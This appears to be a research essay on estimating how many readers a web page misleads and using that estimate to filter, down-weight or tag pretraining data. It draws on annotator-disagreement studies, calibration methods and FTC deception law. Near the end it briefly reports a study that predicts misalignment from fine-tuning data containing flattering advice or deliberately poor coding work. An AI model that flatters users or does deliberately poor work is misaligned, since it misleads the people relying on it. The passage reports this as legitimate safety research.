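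Asking several models measures how much differences in their training change their answers. But models that learned from similar text may miss the same things, so their agreement is weak evidence that readers would agree. MM-Misleading kept only the previews that two models labelled alike, so its filter has this weakness.

A developer can ask one model to answer as a series of invented readers, or personas, such as a retired teacher who has lived in the town for 30 years. The differences between their answers reflect what the model associates with each description, which may differ from how such people read the text.

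The same probability from a model can reflect disagreement among readers or the model's own uncertainty. Suppose a model gives a 0.4 chance that an informed reader would call the burglary page misleading. It may have learned that 40% of such readers object to pages like this one. Or it may be unable to determine whether the town had a handful of burglaries, in which case all informed readers would object, or several hundred, in which case none would. The true share would then be 1 or 0, and 0.4 would be a bad estimate of that share either way.

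Readers can also disagree when each of them is sure, as the informed and general raters of the burglary page may well have done. A model that had the counts and gave its own verdict might answer yes every time. Its certainty would be reasonable, but its answers would not reflect the general readers' judgments.

### How well models predict disagreement

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models could predict how human raters had divided over hate speech, emotions in social media posts and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They compared sampling the model's answer repeatedly with asking it what proportion of raters would say yes. In 120 matched comparisons, the stated proportion was closer to the human split 92.5% of the time on randomly chosen items and 98.3% of the time on contested items, where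 the minority made up between a third and a half of the raters.

The wording of the sampling question probably explains much of this. The model had to give the most likely human label, so even if it correctly estimated that 40% of raters would say yes, it could answer "no" in all ten runs and produce a share of 0. Sampling did better at predicting the majority label.

Ni and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps. They compared DeepSeek-R1 models, trained to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The reasoning models were closer to the human split in 62% of comparisons on randomly chosen items, but in only 18% on contested items. Ni and colleagues point out that this training rewards finding a single correct answer, whereas many labelling tasks allow several. Longer reasoning did not significantly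 improve the reasoning models' predictions on contested items. Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step did help, and their predictions were better than the same models' direct answers in 70% of comparisons. These win rates show how often one method was better, but not by how much.

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the reasoning text itself by comparing the option probabilities of seven reasoning models before and after they reasoned, on three sets of items from ChaosNLI. Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the human distribution in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and item set. This did not depend on getting the top answer right more often. On one set, accuracy fell for five of the seven models, while the probabilities moved closer to the human distribution for six.

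The researchers then gave each model the reasoning that the other models had written. Models that read the same reasoning agreed on the top answer but assigned different probabilities, which suggests that the reasoning did not determine the whole distribution. The source of the reasoning accounted for about 99% of the variation in accuracy, but only 9% to 22% of the variation in distance from the human distribution, depending on the item set. The model that read the reasoning accounted for 68% to 83% of the variation in distance.

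Much of the reasoning's effect on the top answer came from its very end. On one item set, the reasoning explained 65% of the variation in accuracy when models were given the first nine-tenths of the text, and over 99% when they were given all of it. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because reasoning often ends with an explicit conclusion. If it ended with "so the page is misleading", the model would then put most of its probability on that answer, even if earlier steps had included the point that general readers would see nothing wrong.

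These results conflict less than they might seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared the same models before and after reasoning, and averaged over all items. Ni and colleagues compared models with different training, and found the harm on contested items. Contested items matter more for scoring misleading text, since a majority label would be enough for pages on which readers agree.

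Larger models don't reliably match disagreement among human raters better than smaller ones. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) ran each model five times on each of 300 TikTok posts connected with a 2024 state election in Germany. Human raters often disagreed about whether a post was intolerant. On that question, the middle-sized model in each of two families came closer to the raters' shares than the largest did, with Brier scores of 0.17 against 0.31 for Gemma 3 and 0.12 against 0.20 for Qwen 2.5 VL. The largest Qwen model was slightly better on the other two contested questions, so smaller models have no general advantage. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them more confident, which reduces the variation between runs.

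### Personas

Most descriptions of a reader contain little that would help a model restore the missing variation, although personas are an obvious way to try. In an early test, *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) used regressions and found that persona variables explain little of the variation in human raters' answers. Even a model that plays a persona perfectly can't get more information from these variables than they contain.

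Developers also have to decide which personas to include. Recruiting real readers is slow and expensive, so many researchers have a language model write the persona descriptions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, warn that current methods are ad hoc and lead to systematic biases in the results. An estimate based on a thousand such personas could therefore be very precise but not describe any real population.

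For the burglary page, the most useful persona would be someone who knows the town's burglary figures. Telling a model to play this reader doesn't give it the figures, so someone has to find them and the developer has to put them in the prompt. If every persona shares that prompt, the model must ignore the figures when it plays a general reader. It therefore seems best to use a separate prompt for each audience group, containing only what that group would know.

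### What models take a text to imply

To predict the misled share, a model must also work out what readers will think a page implies. Arai and Ren (2026) tested this in *DRInQ* with questions whose implied meaning depends on who is speaking and why. People and models read a short description of the situation and chose the most likely implied comment from five options. On a hard subset of 400 items, people averaged 89%, while most of the 12 models scored around 60%. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%.

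Many of the models' errors came from overinterpreting the situation. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help. Models chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", apparently because they treated the confidence as condescension. In another item, models treated a parent's sheepish expression as an apology, where people saw only mild embarrassment about making a request.

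The way Arai and Ren selected items exaggerates the gap between models and people. They kept only items on which at least four of five people agreed, which nearly guarantees a human score of 80% or more, and they chose the hard subset partly because models and people disagreed on it. On the full set, GPT-4o reached 82%. The smallest model tested, GPT-5-Nano, rose from 41% to 73% with better instructions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. But a model that finds implications most readers wouldn't draw will overestimate how many people a page misleads.

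Models can also miss implications that people notice. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues collected 271 implicatures, each with a later remark that cancels it. In one, someone who offers to help is told that Cai was looking for somebody to buy drinks, which implies that the helper could do it. The speaker then adds that Cai must have got round to it by now. A model passed the full test if it first favoured the implied belief and then gave it a lower probability after the second remark.

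On 50 examples from real telephone conversations, people recognised the implied belief 78% of the time and the best model 60%. All the other models in the main comparison did worse than chance. On the full test, people scored 72% and the best model 40%. Models did much better on standard cases such as "some", which implies "not all". However, two of them got every such case right without seeing the sentence, so a model may score highly on familiar implicatures only because it already favoured the correct answer.

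Cancellation matters for misleading text because a page can imply something in its headline and correct it further down. If the burglary page gave the counts in its second paragraph, a scorer would have to lower its estimate of the share of readers misled, but not to zero, since some would stop at the headline. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 kept its belief 96% of the time after an irrelevant remark in these conversations, but changed it correctly only 32% of the time after a cancelling remark. Such a model might give the corrected page nearly the same score as the original.

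De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, asked GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 2 for an open list of what they could infer from 30 short texts, then had them discard any inferences they judged unsupported. People who checked the lists agreed with most entries but added many more. The models were more cautious than people about texts rich in social detail, while people became more cautious about short factual ones. Some of the models' caution may come from the instruction to discard weak inferences.

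Models therefore err in both directions, depending on the text and the task, so a developer can't correct a corpus score by subtracting the same amount from every page. Part of the problem may shrink as models improve, since Hota and Jokinen (2025) report in *Implicature in Interaction* that larger models come closer to human readings of indirect requests to a chatbot.

### Misleadingness scores for 2.6 million posts

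In a study of what people post after receiving a Community Note, Chuai and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to score about 2.57 million posts on X from 0 (not misleading) to 1 (extremely misleading). They chose this smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 because of the cost of scoring so many posts. The model had no web search.

To check the scores, they ran the same procedure on 2,159 claims that PolitiFact had rated, and then repeated it with the full-sized model:

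| PolitiFact rating | Number of claims | Mean score, GPT-5.4 mini | Mean score, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 67 | 0.656 | 0.369 |
| Mostly true | 134 | 0.763 | 0.545 |
| Mostly false | 200 | 0.873 | 0.774 |
| False | 1,758 | 0.918 | 0.895 |

Both models put the four groups in the right order, but the mini model's average for true claims was 0.656, which a reader who takes the scale literally would see as a warning. Some of these high scores may be deserved, since a true claim can mislead, but that can't explain why the full model's average for the same claims was 0.369. The prompt may have contributed to the high scores, because it listed "presents an unverified claim as a fact" as a sign of misleadingness, and a model without web search can't verify much.

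With a cut-off of 0.5, the average true claim would be labelled misleading by the mini model but not by the full one. Chuai and colleagues avoided this by using the PolitiFact ratings to choose a cut-off of 0.86 for the mini model. It caught 92.3% of the false and mostly false claims, but also flagged 47.8% of the true and mostly true ones. With the full model and a cut-off of 0.742, the figures were 90.8% and 34.3%. A cut-off chosen for one model therefore can't simply be reused for another, even within the same family.

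The errors matter more in a corpus where misleading pages are rare. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 pages are misleading and the mini model's error rates stay the same. The 0.86 cut-off would flag about 4,600 of the misleading pages and 45,400 of the others, so only about 9% of the flagged pages would be misleading. The real proportion would probably be higher, because PolitiFact tends to check claims that someone already doubts, and ordinary pages should score lower than those claims. Posts without a matching note averaged 0.467. Raising the cut-off would flag fewer fair pages but miss more misleading ones. The average post with a displayed note scored 0.732, already below 0.86.

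Chuai and colleagues use the score as a proxy for comparing groups of posts, and describe posts above the cut-off as classified by a model, not as verified misinformation. That is a reasonable use of scores that rank posts correctly. Scoring individual pages in a corpus requires more than correct ranking, and the PolitiFact test left out the most relevant cases, claims rated half true, which is the rating closest to the burglary page. The model was also prompted to rate how misleading a post was, not how many readers it would mislead, so a score of 0.656 does not predict that 65.6% of readers would draw a false conclusion.

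### Fitting the scores to human readers

A developer can put model scores on a meaningful scale by comparing them with what people conclude from a few hundred pages. These pages should cover the whole range of scores and several kinds of text, because a random sample might contain few pages that mislead anyone. With five informed and five general readers for each of 500 pages, the developer would need 5,000 readings, which would cost $5,000 even at a dollar each.

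Each reader writes down what they learned from the page before seeing any list of possible conclusions. This is because people in De Santis and colleagues' study readily accepted the models' lists but had much to add. Someone else then checks what the readers wrote against the evidence. At half an hour per page, this would take 250 hours. The developer also needs a baseline from people in the same groups who haven't read the page.

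For each page and each group, the developer then asks a model what share of those readers would draw the unsupported conclusion. Ni and colleagues' results suggest that asking for the share directly will work better than sampling repeated verdicts. Call the model's answer s. A simple way to fit it to the human results for group g is

logit(predicted misled share) = a_g + b_g × logit(s)

where logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x)). The developer chooses a_g and b_g to minimise the cross-entropy against what the individual readers concluded. If the model's scores are too high throughout, a_g will be negative. With a_g = −2 and b_g = 1, for example, a score of 0.656 becomes 0.21 and a score of 0.918 becomes 0.60. Temperature scaling could not make the first of these corrections, which crosses 0.5.

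The fit corrects the level of the scores, but as long as b_g is positive it never changes their order within a group. If the model gives the burglary page the same score as a page about a city where burglaries rose from 400 to 600, the two scores will still be equal after the fit. The developer should set aside some of the human-rated pages and check whether the model ranks them correctly. If it doesn't, more calibration won't fix the ranking, and the developer will have to give the model better evidence or train it differently.

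The developer also has to check calibration separately for each audience group. A single fit to both groups could predict 0.4 for pages like the burglary one and look calibrated on average, even though it would be 0.4 too high for informed readers and 0.4 too low for general readers. Checking each kind of text separately is also useful, since models may overestimate what people infer from a crime report and underestimate what they infer from a personal story.

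These checks need a reasonable number of pages. If the developer sorts the 500 pages into five equal bands by score, each band has 100 pages and 500 readings per group. For a misled share near 0.4, the standard error would be about 0.02 if all the readings were independent. Readers of the same page tend to reach similar conclusions, so the actual standard error will be higher, up to about 0.05 if they always agree. This is precise enough to detect an error as large as the one in the burglary example, but not a difference of a few percentage points between groups.

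If the developer then trains a cheaper model to imitate the calibrated scores, they should test it on the human-rated pages as well as against the larger model, because it may have copied the larger model's remaining mistakes. The developer has to repeat the fit whenever the scoring model or its prompt changes, but can reuse the human answers.

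## From a distribution of judgments to a decision about a document

If a developer stores the share of raters who call a page misleading and then flags every page above 0.5, the labels are the same as those from a majority vote. The burglary page, at 0.4, stays in the corpus either way. Training on shares may still improve a model's estimates for new pages, but the 0.5 rule treats a page at 0.4 the same as a page at 0. Keeping the distribution changes a corpus only if the developer uses it another way, such as by moving the cut-off, weighting documents differently, calculating separate figures for audience groups, or tagging documents with the figures.

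### Five rules for one page

Suppose that 20% of the burglary page's readers know the town's figures, and that these informed readers and the general readers respond as they did on the panel of ten. Then 80% of informed readers would call the page misleading, and 80% of general readers would be misled by it. The table shows the result of applying five rules to the page, with a cut-off of 0.3 for all except the majority vote.

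| Rule | Figure for the page | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the panel | 4 of 10 | Keep |
| Verdict share of the panel | 0.4 | Flag |
| Verdict share weighted to the readership | 0.16 | Keep |
| Misled share weighted to the readership | 0.64 | Flag |
| Highest misled share in any audience group | 0.8 | Flag |

The majority vote and the panel's verdict share use the same ten answers and differ only in their cut-off. Weighting the verdict share to the readership reverses the decision, because general readers don't object to the page. Both rules that use the misled share would flag the page even at a cut-off of 0.5. For this page, then, the question the developer asks readers matters more than the cut-off.

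A second panel would also be more likely to repeat some of these decisions than others. Suppose the developer recruited another five informed and five general readers who answered at the same underlying rates. The panel's verdict share would exceed 0.3 only if at least four of the five informed readers said yes. The chance of that is about 74%, so roughly one panel in four would keep the page. The weighted misled share would exceed 0.3 if at least two of the five general readers drew the unsupported conclusion, which has a chance of over 99%.

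Taking the highest misled share in any group protects small audiences, such as the physicians who read "significant" as a statistical term. But this rule becomes unreliable with many groups and few readers in each. Suppose a page misleads 10% of every group, and the developer asks five people from each. With two groups, the chance that at least one shows a misled share above 0.3 is 16%. With ten, it is 57%. A developer who uses this rule should define only a few groups and recruit many readers from each.

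### Deriving the cut-off from the costs

The costs of the two possible errors can justify a particular cut-off. If the developer keeps a page, it will mislead some readers. If the developer removes it, readers who would have understood it correctly lose it. Let m be the misled share, H the harm from misleading one reader, and B the benefit to one reader who draws no unsupported conclusion. The average cost per reader is then mH for keeping the page and (1 − m)B for removing it. Removal is better when

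mH > (1 − m)B, which is the same as m > B/(B + H)

If the harm equals the benefit, the cut-off is 0.5. If misleading a reader is four times as bad as depriving a reader of the page, the cut-off is 0.2, and if it is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 0.1. A developer who uses 0.3 is treating the harm as about 2.3 times the benefit, even if they didn't choose that ratio deliberately. The burglary page has a weighted misled share of 0.64, so it should be removed unless the harm is less than about 0.56 times the benefit.

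When groups have different stakes, the developer can add up the costs group by group. If w_g is the share of the readership in group g, removal is better when

Σ_g w_g × [m_g H_g − (1 − m_g)B_g] > 0

The drug report misleads all the physicians who read it, who make up 5 of every 100 readers, and nobody else. If each of the other 95 gains 1 unit from the report, removing it is better only if misleading a physician does more than 19 units of harm (95/5). Harm that large seems quite possible when the physician might prescribe the drug to hundreds of patients. Under the highest-group rule, the developer would remove the report without making this comparison, even if the physicians' mistake were trivial.

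This derivation doesn't work for the verdict share, because a reader who calls a page misleading has usually not been harmed by it. Developers who have only verdict shares could use them to choose which pages to examine more closely. They could also ask a sample of readers what they believe and check how the share who were misled relates to the verdict share.

### The significant minority in advertising law

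Under US law, an advertisement can be deceptive even if it misleads well under half of consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Its policy statement on deception counts a material practice as deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" (FTC, 1983). An interpretation can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it. When an advertisement conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. If the burglary page were an advertisement for alarms, the seller could not defend it by saying that some readers took it to mean only that the number had gone up.

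The FTC judges a message aimed at a particular audience by its effect on a reasonable member of that audience. It would judge a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know, and a supposed cure marketed to terminally ill people by its effect on an ordinary member of that group. This approach is close to measuring the misled share by audience group, but the FTC considers the groups a seller targets, and the writer of a web page may not have targeted anyone.

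The statement also excludes some readings. It quotes a 1963 case about the belief that all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark. A bakery elsewhere does not deceive the public by using the name, because the misunderstanding is unreasonable and limited to an insignificant number of people. A cut-off on the share of people misled would also exclude very rare readings, but it would not exclude careless readings that are common.

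Finally, the false impression must be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers buy or do. Developers could borrow this requirement by measuring only conclusions that matter to readers. A mistaken belief about burglary would probably qualify, because it might lead someone to buy an alarm or decide against moving to the town.

The statement gives no percentage, but individual cases do. Preston and Richards (1986), in *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising*, reviewed the FTC's record. They found that it had acted on survey figures of 9%, 14% and 15%, and had rejected charges when only 1.4%, or 2% to 4%, of people saw the alleged meaning. Appeals courts have accepted similar figures:

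| Case | Share in the survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodes Pharmacal, 1952 | 9% | FTC found deception |
| Benrus Watch, 1964 | 14% | FTC found deception |
| Firestone, "The Safe Tire", 1973 | 15.3% | Court upheld the FTC |
| Mylanta Night Time Strength, 2002 | 15% | Court upheld a temporary ban |
| Firestone, a different alleged meaning, 1972 | 1.4% | FTC rejected the charge |
| Bristol-Myers, Dry Ban antiperspirant, 1975 | 2% to 4% | FTC rejected the charge |

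In *Firestone Tire Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, Firestone's own survey found that 15.3% of tyre buyers took its advertisement to mean that every tyre was free from defects or safe however people used it. Firestone pointed out that a large majority had understood a weaker claim, and a majority label would have cleared the advertisement. Edwards (1973), writing for the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, replied that it was hard to overturn the FTC's finding if the advertisement misled "15% (or 10%)" of the buying public.

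The Mylanta case also involved a baseline. Novartis objected to a rival's antacid, Mylanta Night Time Strength, partly because the name suggested relief that lasted all night. A survey of 432 people showed this product to one group and Mylanta Extra Strength to another. About 30% of the first group thought that relief would last all night, compared with less than 5% of the second. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, accepted the 25-point difference as evidence of deception. Of those who got the all-night message, 60% had mentioned the product's name in their answers, so the court attributed at least 15% to the name alone and held that this was also enough. It cited an earlier case as support for a figure as low as 7.5%.

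These figures are weaker precedents than they look. Preston and Richards note that the percentages in later FTC cases were typically higher, and that the FTC has never fixed a minimum. They also cite a study of 3,337 FTC cases from 1916 to 1973, in which the advertisements were the only tangible evidence 87.2% of the time, so the commissioners usually read an advertisement and decided for themselves what it conveyed. Courts can also set surveys aside. Kelley Drye's *Third Circuit Indicates Judicial Disenchantment with Consumer Survey Evidence* describes a case about Havana Club rum. According to a survey in that case, the brand name led 18% of consumers to believe the rum was made in Cuba or from Cuban ingredients. The label also called it "Puerto Rican Rum", and as the article's title suggests, the survey did not persuade the court.

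Two commissioners who dissented from the 1983 statement reasoned in a way similar to the cost formula. According to Preston and Richards, the commissioners thought that 20% or 25% would generally be a substantial number of consumers, but that a smaller percentage might be enough if the deception could cause physical injury or large financial losses. In the formula, a cut-off of 25% corresponds to a harm three times the benefit, a cut-off of 20% corresponds to a harm four times the benefit, and larger harms lower the cut-off further.

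Advertisers objected that people misunderstand everything to some extent, and the same objection applies to corpus scores. Their trade association funded a study in which Jacob Jacoby and colleagues showed short television clips to 2,700 people in shopping malls and asked true-or-false questions about them. Thirty percent of the answers were wrong. By this argument, a regulator should count only error above 30%, which would have cleared Firestone.

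Preston and Richards reply that the study measured miscomprehension rather than deception. Miscomprehension is a mismatch between what people think a message said and what it did say, while deception is a mismatch between what they believe and the facts about the product. General readers of the burglary page can repeat its claim accurately and still draw a conclusion that the counts don't support. The Mylanta survey suggests another reply, that each claim needs its own baseline. Its control group had an error rate below 5%, so an average of 30% across many messages would have been a poor baseline for that product.

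Developers should still hesitate to copy the law's percentages. When a court bans an advertisement, the seller can usually reword it and consumers lose very little, so B in the formula is small and the cut-off should be low. Nobody is likely to rewrite a web page because a developer dropped it from a corpus, so the model loses anything useful in it, which is a reason for a higher cut-off.

### Removing, down-weighting and tagging

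A developer who has a misled share for each document can remove documents above a cut-off, give them less weight in training, or keep them and attach the share as a tag. The burglary page, for example, has a misled share of 0.4 on the panel of ten.

Removal drops the document if the cut-off is 0.3 and keeps it at full weight if the cut-off is 0.5. A small error in the estimate can therefore decide whether a document near the cut-off is kept, while a larger error has no effect if the estimate stays on the same side of the cut-off.

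With down-weighting, the developer might give each document a weight of 1 minus its misled share, which is 0.6 here. The training program can then multiply the document's loss by 0.6 or include the document with a probability of 0.6. Small errors in the share now have small effects, since documents at 0.29 and 0.31 get weights of 0.71 and 0.69. But weighting doesn't change the text, so if the corpus has 1,000 pages like the burglary one, the model still trains on the equivalent of 600 pages that give a percentage without the counts.

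Down-weighting is also hard to justify by comparing harms and benefits alone. If a page's harms and benefits are both proportional to its weight, then whenever reducing the weight helps, reducing it to zero helps more. Intermediate weights make more sense for repetitive material. A model learns less from the hundredth report of a town's crime figures than from the first, so a developer might reasonably want some of these reports but not all.

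With tagging, the developer puts a short description before the document, for example that it misleads 80% of general readers and no informed ones. The model is meant to learn which kinds of text go with which figures, so that the developer can later prompt it for text with low figures. Removal and weighting both reduce the distribution to a single number before training, whereas a tag can include separate figures for each group. The model may learn the document's claim and ignore the tag, so the developer would have to test whether the tag has the intended effect.

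Courts face a similar choice between banning a message and adding a disclaimer. In the Mylanta case, the Third Circuit advised lower courts to consider the narrowest remedy that would protect the public. It doubted that disclaimers could correct false claims, but thought they might dispel misleading messages that a product's name merely implies. That reasoning would favour tagging the burglary page, because its only claim is true.

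However, a true qualification helps only readers who can see why it matters. FindLaw's *Church & Dwight Co., Inc. v. SPD Swiss Precision Diagnostics, GMBH* reproduces an appeal ruling about a pregnancy test that also estimated the number of weeks since ovulation. Doctors date a pregnancy from the last menstrual period, which usually gives a figure about two weeks higher. The manufacturer revised the front of the box to say that the test estimates "Weeks Since Ovulation", but the court upheld a finding, supported by survey evidence, that the revised box was misleading. A buyer who doesn't know how doctors count wouldn't learn about the difference from those words. A tag that said only "context missing" might fail in the same way, so it seems better to name the unsupported conclusion or, if someone has found the counts, to include them.

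### How developers score corpora now

Most recent filtering projects look for unsafe or low-quality text, and their scores contain little usable disagreement. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters that removed duplicates and sexual content and scrubbed sensitive personal information. It doesn't list misleading text among the targets, though it describes plans for filters tailored to individual harms.

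Language models used to score documents often score each one only once. In one of the filters in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B scores sample documents and a smaller classifier filters the whole dataset, much as in FineWeb-Edu. The model was prompted to judge usefulness but also to exclude harmful content, so a low score could mean that a page was either useless or harmful.

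*Safety Pretraining* (2025) scores each document with two automated methods, one of which uses the language model Qwen 2.5-7B, and keeps the higher score to miss as few unsafe documents as possible. With yes-or-no labels from human raters, the same rule would flag a page as soon as one person said yes, so it would flag the burglary page. But false alarms become more common as the panel grows. If each rater independently flags 5% of fair pages by mistake, a panel of two will flag about 10% of them and a panel of ten about 40%. The paper names over-censoring of informative content as a major challenge, and taking the higher score makes that worse. A cut-off on the share of raters who flag a page would let a developer add raters without this side effect.

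Human experts labelled the test pages for *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), which covers several kinds of harmful content. Their labels for the 491 pages had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, and when they disagreed about a page, they discussed it further to refine the guidelines. This makes sense when unclear definitions cause the disagreement, but on the burglary page the discussion would turn the general readers into informed ones.

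Projects also differ in how they choose the cut-off. Many fix the amount of text to keep. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) keeps the top 10% of tokens by default, while *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) includes tests at 10% and 20%. Fixing the amount makes it easy to compare filters fairly, but it would be an odd way to deal with misleading text, because the decision about the burglary page would depend on how bad the other pages were. If 2% of a corpus seriously misled its readers, removing the worst 10% would discard a lot of harmless text, while removing the worst 1% would leave half of the misleading text in the corpus.

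Keeping a fixed amount also causes trouble when scores are whole numbers. *Follow the Gradient* uses a scale from 0 to 5, so the cut-off could fall within a large group of documents with the same score. A random draw then decided which of them to keep. Shares could break some of these ties. For example, two documents might both have a rounded score of 4, even though nearly all readers of one drew a false conclusion and readers of the other were split.

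None of these projects trained a model on a corpus scored with labels that preserve disagreement about whether text misleads, so their results can't show whether any of the rules for the burglary page would produce a better model.

### Cost, contested text and long documents

Storing all ten answers costs almost nothing, but collecting them and checking readers' conclusions against evidence is expensive. A cheap first pass can reduce that expense. *Towards Safer Pretraining* used a prompt designed to catch anything remotely harmful, which narrowed a million random web pages to about 50,000 for the later stages. However, a first pass can miss misleading pages that look ordinary. "Burglaries rose 50 per cent" contains no suspicious words, so the prompt would have to look for gaps such as percentages without counts. Developers should also have people read a random sample of the pages that the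 first pass rejects.

A low cut-off may remove a lot of useful text, as heuristic filters already do. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) warns that lists of blocked domains and keywords can accidentally exclude a large amount of data. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on building an Arabic model, accepts the loss of a small portion of useful text because the filters remove much more noise. That trade is fair when the discarded pages are mostly junk, but pages that readers disagree about often cover politics, medicine or new research, where a model needs to learn what people dispute and why.

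*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) suggests that a model can lose nearly a tenth of its pretraining documents without obvious damage. To study how writing about AI affects a model's behaviour, the team used a keyword list that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, deliberately accepting many false alarms. They replaced the flagged documents with random ones from the rest of the corpus, and the resulting models did about as well on general capability benchmarks. However, such benchmarks would be unlikely to reveal a poorer grasp of one contested subject, and the paper calls its keyword method probably unsuitable for production.

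Replacement text may also run short. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* kept only 10% of the Arabic data and had to repeat the remaining text ten times. Developers working in languages with less text therefore have more reason to prefer tags or a high cut-off.

Party loyalty can distort verdict shares on contested text, which is another reason to base removal on the misled share. When people dispute the evidence itself, as with the effects of the national debt, tagging seems better than removal because a tag can include a figure for each body of evidence.

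Long documents need different treatment. Suppose the burglary claim is one passage in a report of 100 passages, and the other 99 are sound. Averaging over passages gives the report a misled share of 0.0064, which hides the problem. Taking the highest passage score gives 0.64, which would mark the whole report as misleading. Using the highest score also penalises long reports. If a scorer wrongly flags each sound passage with an independent probability of 1%, it will flag 63% of sound reports with 100 passages.

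Under the cost formula, if each passage is worth 1 unit to a reader who draws no false conclusion from it, removing the whole report loses 99.36 units per reader. Removal is then better only if misleading one reader does more than about 155 units of harm (99.36/0.64). Removing just the burglary passage is better if that harm exceeds 0.56 units. So it makes sense to remove or tag passages rather than whole documents.

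The scorer still has to see the passage in context, because other parts of the report may correct it. The FTC likewise considers the whole advertisement, examining "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". But it warns that accurate text may not remedy a false headline, because reasonable consumers may only glance at the headline.

### When the reader is a model

The most basic objection is that the misled share measures a document's effect on people, but the document will be used to train a model. Training on one page changes the model's parameters very slightly, and those changes combine with the effects of millions of other documents. A page that misleads most people might therefore have no detectable effect on the model, and a phrase that no human would take seriously might have a large effect if it appeared often enough.

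Human readers are therefore a better proxy for some purposes than for others. If the model learns to repeat that burglaries "rose 50 per cent" without the counts, people who read its answers will draw the same conclusion they drew from the page. The share of human readers misled by the page is directly relevant to that risk, but it is much less informative about whether the model will itself claim that burglary has become a serious problem.

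The figures for separate groups may help a little here. The model is more like an informed reader if the corpus also contains the town's police statistics and the model connects them with the page, and closer to a general reader if the counts appear nowhere else. A developer can't assume that the model will make the connection, but could check whether the counts are in the corpus.

Data can also be scored by its effect on the model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) does this for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. It predicts what undesirable behaviour a dataset will cause and uses the predictions to help a language model decide which examples to drop. In one test, half of the 1,000 examples were harmless and half contained either flattering business advice or deliberately poor coding work. The language model removed the bad examples more accurately with the predictions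 than without them.

The paper also tested this on real fine-tuning data. With GPT-4.1, misalignment as measured by Petri, an automated auditing tool, rose by 0.09 after filtering with the predictions, by 0.12 after ordinary filtering and by 0.13 with no filtering. It rose most, by 0.21, when half the data was removed at random. The differences between the filters are small, and fine-tuning data may affect a model differently from a web page among billions. Still, the experiment measures how the trained model behaves after filtering, which labels from human readers can't do.

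A similar test for misleading text would compare small models trained on different versions of a corpus. One version would contain many pages like the burglary page, each about a different invented town. Another would add the counts to those pages, and others would remove, down-weight or tag them. The researcher would then ask each model how serious burglary had become in those towns and calculate how often it gave an unsupported answer. If the pages that misled a larger share of human readers also led to more unsupported answers from the models, human readers would be a reasonable proxy for a page's effect on models. If they didn't, developers would need to measure that effect directly, and could use the human figures to judge what the finished model writes.
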